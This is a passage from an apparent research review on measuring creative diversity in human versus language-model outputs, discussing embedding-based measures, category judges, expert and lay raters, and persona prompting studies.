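| Human pool | D_ideas | D_wording | Measured diversity | Rho (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals with the same editor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Crowd workers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
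| Crowd workers, many using dialect or a second language | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

When an embedding program mistakes differences in wording for differences in ideas, it most inflates the diversity scores of pools with varied spelling, dialect or second-language phrasing. The error adds almost nothing to the score of a model that writes every answer in the same tidy prose, so the model looks less varied than people even when its ideas are just as different.

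In a comparison of real essays, people varied much more than models in style but about equally in meaning. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same prompts. With an embedding program for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With a program for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Rho was therefore 1.00 for meaning and 0.26 for style.

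The tie on meaning is weak evidence that the models' ideas were as varied as people's. The essays cover several prompts, so many pairs differ in topic, which could hide repetition within a topic. The style result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that an embedding program that mixes style with meaning will give people higher diversity scores.

Wording might also explain why Dong and Yakura found L2 writers' metaphors slightly more varied than L1 writers'. Unusual English phrasing could produce such a small difference even if the ideas were equally varied. Sorting the metaphors by vehicle, the thing each writer compares the experience to, would help to show whether the ideas differed in variety or only the wording did.

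Variety in wording is sometimes worth measuring for its own sake. A teacher reading thirty essays may care that they all sound alike, even if the arguments differ. But researchers make an error when they use variety in wording as evidence about variety in ideas.

### Sorting answers into categories

Deng and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording by sorting each product idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product type. A language model first gave the ideas detailed labels, then merged these into 21 broad themes. The researchers revised the themes into 28 categories, and GPT-4o assigned every idea one goal, one need and one product type. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

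The distance between two ideas is the number of these three labels on which they differ. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope would probably differ only on the fitness goal, strength for one and cardio for the other, which would give a distance of 1. Pairs of human ideas differed on 2.4 labels on average, so this measure would also treat the kettlebell and the jump rope as fairly similar.

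Sorting ideas into categories ignores every difference within a category. A smart kettlebell and a smart barbell would probably fall in the same category and have a distance of 0. A short list of categories also limits how varied a pool can look. A hundred ideas from ten people covered 26.3 of the 28 categories on average, so a more varied group could hardly have scored higher.

The table gives the scores of the same ideas on five measures, averaged over repeated draws of ten people and ten GPT-4o sessions, with ten ideas from each. The last column is the model's score divided by the human score.

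| Measure | People | GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered | 26.3 | 18.8 | 0.71 |
| Combinations of categories covered | 59.2 | 39.5 | 0.67 |
| Average number of labels on which two ideas differ | 2.40 | 2.05 | 0.85 |
| Share of unique concepts, by an embedding threshold | 99.3% | 86.4% | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance from the rest of the pool | 11.5 | 7.0 | 0.61 |

The model scores lower than people on every measure, by 13 to 39 per cent. The measures have different scales, so no single ratio is correct. The two embedding measures give the largest and smallest gaps, so embeddings don't always exaggerate the difference. Deng and colleagues suggest in their main text that embeddings tend to do so, but acknowledge in an appendix that only one of the two did.

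The embedding threshold counts nearly all the human ideas as unique, although a hundred of them fell into only 59 combinations of categories. The threshold may count reworded ideas as new, or the categories may merge ideas that really differ. The score also depends on the size of the pool, because an idea is more likely to have a near match in a larger pool. With all 990 ideas on each side, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

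Even with fixed categories, the result depends on which judge assigns the labels. When Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled the ideas that GPT-4o had labelled, the two models chose the same label 77 per cent of the time. If disagreements were independent across an idea's three labels, the models would agree on all three for fewer than half of the ideas. With Gemini as the judge, the human pool covered 224 label combinations instead of 208, and GPT-4o's ideas covered 90 instead of 89. The average label distance barely changed for people's ideas but fell for GPT-4o's, which lowered rho from 0.84 to 0.77.

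If researchers don't fix the categories in advance, the number of ideas they count can vary far more. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering programs on the embeddings of 2,150 time metaphors. One found more than 40 groups, another five and the third four.

They also had a language model label the vehicles in 750 newer metaphors, then calculated an effective number of vehicles:

effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

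Here *pᵢ* is the share of vehicle *i*, and a result of 3 means that the pool is as varied as one with three equally common vehicles. The result was 6.2, but 132 of the answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. People can also put several ideas into one answer, so a judge needs a rule for counting them.

### Summaries, comparisons and classifiers

Stories are too long to describe with a few simple labels, so some researchers reduce them to plot summaries before comparing them. This removes most differences in spelling and style, but it also discards tone, narrative voice and any detail the summariser treats as unimportant. If two stories differ mainly in how the narrator feels about dying, their one-sentence summaries may be identical.

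Removing the original wording narrows the gap between models and people by an amount that depends on the task. Reducing Azad and Baten's stories to plot summaries brought the models noticeably closer to people but didn't close the gap. Rewriting the MBA students' and GPT-4's product ideas in a common style closed little of the gap.

Human readers can compare full stories, as they did for Thennal D K and Hatzel. Choosing which of two stories is closer to a third is easier than scoring a story's creativity, but that choice doesn't show whether any two of the stories share a plot. Comparison is also slow. At two minutes a pair, a judge would need about 41 hours for the 1,225 pairs in a set of fifty stories. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that human judgements of diversity are practical only for small sets of texts.

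Automatic judges are cheaper, but their accuracy may depend on who wrote the texts. When the reference was a human story and the candidates were by two different models, the summary method of Thennal D K and Hatzel agreed with people only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the reference was a model's story and the candidates were by a person and a different model, it agreed 88 per cent of the time. The first figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and people also found those harder, agreeing with each other on 73 per cent of them, against 89 per cent for the other kind. Still, a judge with an overall accuracy of 82 per cent can be much less accurate on human writing.

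Another option is to train a classifier to decide whether two texts are equivalent. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2023) used one that sorts pairs of sentences by logical relation. A pair scores 1 if the sentences contradict each other, −1 if one implies the other and 0 otherwise. The diversity of a set is the sum of its pairs' scores. Stasaski and Hearst applied this measure to 9,192 conversations, each with five possible replies written by people.

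The classifier gave replies to questions an average score of 5.72, compared with 4.29 for replies to promises and other commitments. Average embedding distance rounded to 0.71 for both, although replies to questions were very slightly more varied and the difference was statistically significant. The classifier separated the two kinds of reply much more clearly, but it may have mostly detected disagreement. Replies to yes-or-no questions scored especially high, probably because "yes" contradicts "no". Two answers that describe time as a river and as a thief would probably score 0, since the metaphors don't contradict each other.

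Researchers can also train a classifier on people's labels of which answers differ, as Zhang and colleagues did for *NOVELTYBENCH*. But they labelled only pairs of model answers, so the classifier's reported accuracy is weak evidence of how well it handles human answers.

### Expert and lay readers

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested whether different readers would judge the same stories alike. They asked 60 Prolific workers in the United Kingdom and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, which for these words would be posting a letter. After exclusions, 431 stories remained.

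Three groups of judges rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience. The lay judges were 96 other Prolific workers, who rated 273 of the stories. The third group was three language models.

| Judges | Human stories | Model stories | Correctly identified the author as human or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
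| 96 lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Experts rated the individual human stories more than a point higher for originality than the models' stories, while lay readers favored the models' stories by almost as much. But when collective diversity was measured with embeddings, the human stories were more diverse as a group for all four sets of words.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features that predicted each group's ratings. The experts gave higher scores to stories that were far in meaning from the others written with the same words. The lay readers and the language models gave lower scores to those stories and higher scores to stories with more distinct words. Models wrote longer stories and reused stock phrases. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human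 ones.

These predictors don't prove that experts value unusual ideas. The analysis combined human and model stories, which differ in length, style and distance from the other stories. The experts could almost always tell whether a person or a model had written a story, so they may have marked down anything that sounded like AI. Repeating the analysis on the human stories alone would show whether they also prefer the more unusual of those. The experts were two psychology students, so their ratings can't represent those of novelists or editors.

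The result still matters for human pools because researchers sometimes use ratings to remove poor answers. If lay readers prefer stories close to the average, filtering by their ratings would make the pool less varied. Experts might remove different stories and leave a more varied pool.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, recruited judges with more literary experience. Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 judgements of short expressions in passages from *The New Yorker* and from models. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and suited its context. The researchers compared these judgements with a common automatic measure, which scores a phrase as novel if its word sequence is rare in a very large collection of text.

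Rare sequences were more likely to be judged creative, but judges still rated the rarest quarter as not creative about 91 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the expressions judged creative had sequences that were more common than average, including a plain remark that the bottom of the heart is "where blood gathers".

The automatic measure was also less reliable for some writers than for others. In the magazine's fiction, rare phrases suited their context as well as common ones did. In passages by two open models, rarer phrases were less likely to fit. Counting rare phrases would therefore overrate these models relative to the magazine's authors. It might also overrate hurried crowd workers, since typing errors and clumsy sentences are also rare sequences of words.

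Experts also differ in what they notice. About 21 per cent of the expressions struck at least one writer as novel. About three writers judged each expression, and a rough calculation from the reported agreement suggests that only about a fifth of that 21 per cent struck all of them as novel. A single expert's judgement is therefore a poor standard for novelty.

Even when people judge a whole set, they may not judge its variety alone. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites Tevet and Berant's finding that people often confuse variety with quality. A pool of well-written answers could seem more varied than one with the same ideas and more mistakes. Embeddings have the opposite bias, so fluent writers may do better with human judges and less fluent ones with embeddings.

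### Judges from different cultures

A judge may also merge ideas that people from another culture would keep apart. Someone who has never eaten Indian food might label both dal and sambar "lentil soup", while treating shepherd's pie and cottage pie as different dishes. Suppose a pool's answers are spread equally over ten ideas, and a judge who doesn't know the culture merges those ideas into five pairs. The chance that two random answers count as the same then doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, and the pool appears less varied. The judge could also overrate an answer by mistaking a common saying from that culture for an original idea.

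The nearest evidence comes from Thennal D K and Hatzel, who paired readers in India with readers in Nigeria partly to allow for cultural differences in how people interpret stories. The readers' 86 per cent agreement suggests that culture had little effect on which plots they found similar, at least among fluent English speakers reading stories from Reddit and language models.

However, two Indian readers would also disagree sometimes, so with only one reader per country for each comparison, the data can't show how much of the disagreement in the remaining 14 per cent is due to culture. Even when the two readers agree, both might miss a distinction that is obvious to someone in Japan. The readers in Wu and Piper's study slightly preferred morals from their own culture, but that doesn't show that culture affects whether they judge two morals to be the same.

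None of the studies described here directly tests whether judges miss differences between answers from other cultures. Such a test would need at least two judges from each of several cultures, all sorting the same answers by people from those cultures. If judges sorted their own group's answers into more distinct ideas than outsiders did, researchers could estimate how much diversity outsiders miss.

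### Checking whether the judge decides the result

The easiest precaution is to use several measures and choose them before seeing the data. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) did this with measures of meaning, style and shared wording. If people's answers are more varied than the models' only in style and wording, the result doesn't support a claim about ideas. Choosing the measures in advance also stops researchers from reporting only the one with the largest gap.

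Researchers can also change only the judge, as Deng and colleagues did with their two sorting models. The ranking of their prompting methods hardly changed, but the size of the human lead did. Two language models may share faults, so at least one judge should be a person who doesn't know who wrote the answers.

A more thorough check is to measure the judge's errors separately for each pool. Let D now be the share of pairs in a pool that really express different ideas. If the judge wrongly merges a share *a* of those pairs, and wrongly separates a share *b* of the pairs that express the same idea, then

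measured D = D(1 − *a*) + (1 − D)*b*

and so

D = (measured D − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose that a judge wrongly separates 30 per cent of same-idea pairs because their wording varies, and wrongly merges 5 per cent of the pairs that really differ. If 90 per cent of a pool's pairs really differ, the measured figure is 88.5 per cent, which is nearly right. If only 35 per cent differ, the measured figure is about 53 per cent, roughly one and a half times the true one. A poor judge could therefore make people look much more varied than they are when many of them repeat the same idea, as they might if most compare time to a river.

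Estimating *a* and *b* doesn't require labels for every pair. People could label a few hundred pairs from each pool and from the model. They could include extra pairs that look similar, because a random sample from a varied pool may contain hardly any repeated ideas.

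## Comparisons in which models match or exceed the human pool

In a few of the comparisons described so far, models and people were almost equally diverse. Personality profiles brought two models close to the diversity of Prolific workers on slogans, and three models roughly matched eight colleagues once the models could see their own earlier answers. Models clearly exceed people less often. If they do so because the group of people was unusually uniform, a different group would be more diverse than the models again, but changing the group may make little difference if the result is due to the task or the prompt.

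### Fitness products from people and personas

Deng and colleagues report the clearest case of a model exceeding the human pool. Without special instructions, GPT-4o produced much less varied ideas for fitness products than Prolific workers did. After the researchers changed its instructions in two ways, its ideas covered more combinations of fitness goal, psychological need and product type than people's ideas did.

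The researchers recruited 121 people and excluded 22 who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, where they might have consulted a chatbot. The remaining 99 each entered ten ideas, one at a time, and could see their earlier ones. GPT-4o followed the same procedure in 99 separate sessions.

Deng and colleagues then measured variety within and between sessions separately. Within a session, each further idea added an average of 1.02 new categories, out of a possible three, for both people and GPT-4o. Between sessions, the first ideas of ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, while the first ideas of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. The human lead therefore came from differences between people.

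The researchers' explanation is that each person knows a small and peculiar part of what humanity knows, whereas every session with a model draws on the same mixture of knowledge. A birdwatcher, for example, might suggest an app that plans hikes around bird migration. To imitate such differences, the researchers gave each session a persona. One set had 99 well-known figures from the fitness business, such as the co-founders of Peloton and Nike. The other had 99 "ordinary" people drawn at random from a public collection of invented descriptions, among them a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

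With the ordinary personas, ten first ideas covered 14.1 categories, almost the same as for people. With the fitness celebrities, they covered only 12.3, perhaps because texts often mention these celebrities together and the model therefore treats them as similar. But the ordinary personas also reduced variety within each session, from 1.02 new categories per idea to 0.88, presumably because a model playing an ink chemist keeps returning to ink.

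Deng and colleagues countered this with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work in steps. The model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then described each idea in a sentence. Combining this prompting with ordinary personas raised the rate from 0.88 to 1.07.

The table shows how many combinations of categories each set of roughly 990 ideas covered. People covered 208.

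| Instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Chain of thought | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Celebrity personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and chain of thought | 264 | 274 | 263 |

All three models beat people by 26 to 32 per cent with both changes, and none came close to people with neither.

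Deng and colleagues gave another group of Prolific workers similar instructions to make their ideas different, so that the comparison with the model would be fair. The 83 who remained after exclusions covered 184 combinations, slightly fewer than the 196 covered by the first 83 people in the original group. GPT-4o covered 240 in the same number of sessions. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to abandon a line of thought on command. The workers may also have had little reason to try, since the paper mentions no bonus for varied ideas. Baten and colleagues paid such a bonus, and offering one here would help show whether the workers lacked ability or motivation.

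### How large the lead is

Part of the model's lead depends on how it produced its ideas. In the main test, the model planned all ten ideas at once, while people in the original group entered theirs one by one. When GPT-4o with personas also produced its ideas one by one and revised them afterwards, it covered 203 combinations, only 4 per cent more than the 196 that people covered.

The lead also depends on the measure. This table divides each model's score, with ordinary personas and chain of thought, by the human score.

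| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations covered | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Average number of labels on which two ideas differ | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Embedding distance from the rest of the pool | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Every rare idea adds to the number of combinations, even if most of the pool is repetitive. The average difference between two ideas better reflects how often two users would end up with something similar, and the models are barely ahead of people on that measure. They couldn't be much further ahead, because the average can't exceed about 2.68 labels and people already score 2.43. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored just below people, at 2.434 against 2.439.

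People still lead on the embedding measure, perhaps because their wording varies more, as in the example of two people who both recommended fruit. Careful prompting seems to have brought the models to about the human level on this task, with a lead only in the number of unusual combinations.

### Could a broader human pool restore the gap?

Deng and colleagues do not report the age, country, occupation or native language of their participants, so it is hard to say who is missing from the pool. The personas include a South African graduate student, a retired civil servant on the Isle of Man, a dairy farmer and a Muslim scholar who gives fitness advice, so the model was probably imitating a broader group of people than the one it was compared with.

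The mixing formula gives an idea of how much broader the human pool would have to be. It applies to the average label difference, with *d*² as the sum of squared differences between two groups' shares of each category. Matching GPT-4o would mean raising the human average from 2.426 to 2.509, an increase of 0.083. If researchers added an equally large and equally varied second group, they would need

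*d*² / 4 = 0.083, so *d*² ≈ 0.33

The two groups would reach this if, for example, the share of ideas that were apps was 24 percentage points higher in one group and the share that were traditional equipment was 24 points lower, with equally large shifts in fitness goals and psychological needs. That is a big difference, though people who train every day might differ that much from people who have never entered a gym. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, shifts of 15 points would be enough.

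Human diversity would have to rise by 3.4 per cent to match GPT-4o and by 1.4 per cent to match Gemini. In Wu and Piper's study of story morals, pooling 14 languages raised diversity by a little under 2 per cent. A broader pool could therefore plausibly erase the models' lead in average difference, but it seems unlikely to restore anything close to the original gap. It would also have to supply about a quarter more combinations from the same number of people, and no available data show whether it could. The models' diversity could also rise, because Deng and colleagues used only 99 of the more than 200,000 personas in the collection.

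### Why another persona simulation stayed below people

Dong and Yakura also gave models personas, but found that every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool. The two studies differ in at least five ways.

| | Deng and colleagues | Dong and Yakura |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten fitness products | One metaphor for each of four personal experiences |
| Human pool | 99 Prolific workers of unreported background | 644 Prolific workers, about half of them non-native speakers of English |
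| Personas | Jobs, interests and situations of invented people | Age, income, politics and other details of the actual participants |
| Prompting | The model revised its own list | The model did not see or revise earlier answers |
| Main measure | Combinations of categories | Embedding similarity to the rest of the pool |

The choice of measure explains a good part of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues also calculated embedding distance from the rest of the pool, nearly the same measure Dong and Yakura used. In their best condition, converting these distances to a pairwise average in the same way gives a rho of about 0.88 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.98 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Dong and Yakura's best simulation had a rho of about 0.87. The studies used different embedding programs, so the match is only approximate, but people score higher than the models on this measure in both.

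Prompting also affects the comparison. With ordinary personas but no revision, GPT-4o's rho in the fitness study was about 0.75, so much of the later gain came from revising the list. Revising a list can't help in the same way when each persona writes only one metaphor per topic.

The content of the personas may be another reason. A model can build an idea more easily from a mention of ink or library funding than from an age and an income bracket. Giving the same model both kinds of persona on the same task would test this. The human pools are a less likely explanation, because both groups came from Prolific and the L2 writers were only slightly more varied than the L1 writers.

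### Colours, birds and politicians

Demographic personas also fell short in an earlier study of how people think about words. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested ten open seven-billion-parameter models, all since superseded. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people twice chose, from 88 options, the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk". Each model simulated 150 participants, who also chose a colour twice for each of 199 words. In one version, each prompt described a different American by race, gender, home town, age and occupation.

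The diversity score compares how much people differ from each other with how much they differ from themselves:

score = average of |*E*_within − *E*_between| / √2

*E*_within is the distance between one person's two colours for a word, and *E*_between is the average distance between different people's colours. If someone's two colours for "jealousy" are 10 units apart, and different people's colours are 32 apart on average, the score is (32 − 10)/√2, or about 15.6. The human average was 15.8, and no model reached it.

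The score is meant to be higher when people differ consistently from one another than when they answer at random. It doesn't fully succeed, because with only two colours per person, chance alone makes *E*_within differ from *E*_between. This may be why prompts that began with an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia raised the models' diversity more than personas did.

In a second task, people judged whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and answered similar questions about American politicians. Researchers used the patterns of answers to estimate the probability that people hold more than one concept of the same word, which was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below these figures, but a few reached the human level. None of these had received alignment training, which adjusts a model to give preferred answers. *Alignment Reduces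 Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, describes these results in detail but also states that no model approaches human diversity, which is too strong for this task.

The human data came from participants in the United States or from experiments by US-based researchers, and Murthy and colleagues call these people relatively homogeneous. A broader sample would probably leave the models further behind people on colours, and it might also put the few successful models below people on the second task.

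For the word "skin", Murthy and colleagues noticed that people mostly chose lighter tones, while some models gave a wider range. They saw this by looking at the colours and did not test it statistically. The make-up of the human sample probably explains the difference, since a sample with more dark-skinned participants would presumably have chosen more dark tones.

### Dialogue and paraphrases

Models can also look more varied than people when the people had to write something simple. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared the output of six open models of about seven billion parameters with human texts on five tasks. The models' closing lines for dialogues were more varied than the human ones in vocabulary and meaning, but their continuations of stories from Reddit prompts were less varied in vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

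The dialogue result is weak evidence about human conversation because the human lines came from scripts written to help learners practise everyday English. The scriptwriters had good reason to stick to common words and familiar topics. The models had no such restriction and often moved the dialogue to more complex subjects. A comparison with real conversations between fluent speakers could well restore the human lead in diversity.

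Even with better human dialogues, this test would not show whether a model repeats itself when given the same dialogue. Guo and colleagues collected only one line for each of 10,000 dialogues and measured how much those lines differed. A model that always gave the same line for a given dialogue could still score well, because the dialogues themselves differ.

The story comparison has the same limitation, but it shows that the models use a narrower range of sentence structures than people do. At least 99 per cent of the structures in each model's stories fell within the human range, while only 35 to 75 per cent of the structures in human stories fell within a given model's range. Telling the models to be as creative as possible hardly changed their diversity.

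Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) found that ChatGPT paraphrased text in more diverse ways than crowd workers did, according to *Prompting a Large Language Model to Generate Diverse Motivational Messages* (Cox, Abdul and Ooi, 2023). A paraphrase has to keep the original meaning, so it can vary only in wording. The result is therefore similar to the finding that ChatGPT's essays had a more varied vocabulary than people's, and is compatible with people having more diverse ideas. Crowd workers may also change only a word or two if that is enough to get paid, so professional writers might have done better.

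Cox and colleagues gave people and GPT-4 a task in which ideas could vary as well, and the human responses were more diverse. Each side wrote 250 short messages to encourage exercise. To make the human messages varied, the researchers had shown each worker a short phrase for inspiration, choosing phrases that were far apart in meaning. The average distance between messages was 6.90 for people and 4.13 for GPT-4 without the phrases. When GPT-4 was given the same phrases, its average rose to 5.66, or 82 per cent of the human figure.

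Only the last of these is a fair comparison, because the phrases gave the human pool variety it might not otherwise have had. People sometimes ignored a phrase they couldn't use, such as one about a vice president of program development, while GPT-4 generally included it. The human messages were also longer, averaging 24 words compared with about 19 for GPT-4, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

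### One model, many models or many personas

These comparisons can sample one model repeatedly, several models once each, or one model with many personas, and each design needs a different human pool.

As in the earlier example of thirty pupils, the fair comparison for one model's repeated answers is with answers from separate people working alone. Even then, identical prompts probably exaggerate the model's repetition, because real users phrase their requests differently and often mention their own circumstances. To test whether a model has fewer ideas than a person, the list from one session should be compared with one person's list, and the two tied on fitness products.

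Answers from a set of different models show how much variety people could gain by choosing different providers. They should be compared with one answer from each of several people, as Wenger and Kenett did. But Wenger and Kenett's average counts every model equally. If most people use the same one or two models, the variety they actually get will be closer to that of a single model.

A model with many personas should be compared with people who fit the descriptions. Dong and Yakura came closest by basing each persona on a participant. Deng and colleagues' personas had no connection with their participants, so their result shows that a model can match these particular workers but not that it can stand in for them. The result is also relevant to a company willing to write 99 prompts, but it has very little bearing on what happens when 99 customers each type a plain question.

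### Whether newer models are closer to people

Patel and colleagues tested whether models from different companies are becoming more alike. They sorted 68 models into nine periods by release date, collected one answer per model to each prompt, and compared only models from different companies within the same period. The distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the AUT, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on 100 open-ended requests from real users. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

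The study had no human answers, but its results imply that rho would have fallen by at least a fifth on the AUT and by about 6 per cent on the real requests for any human pool whose diversity stayed the same. If people have also become more alike, as the personal statements written after ChatGPT's release suggest, rho would have fallen less.

Format may explain part of the AUT trend. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists, those texts could become more similar even if each model draws on the same range of ideas as before. The earliest periods also contain few models, so a handful of unusual ones could make the starting point look more varied.

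Deng and colleagues' replication found a similar result for a single model with a plain prompt. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's, although its embedding distance from the rest of the pool was slightly higher (7.6 compared with 6.9). With ordinary personas and chain of thought, the two models covered almost the same number of combinations. The gap between models and people may therefore be growing with plain prompts but staying closed with elaborate ones.

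The newest models in these studies date from the summer of 2026. Patel and colleagues included models released up to July, including Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, though the latter gave usable answers to only two of the ten AUT prompts. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but compared it with the same 99 people as before. To measure how the gap between models and people changes, researchers would need to recruit a new human sample in the same way each time they test a new generation of models.
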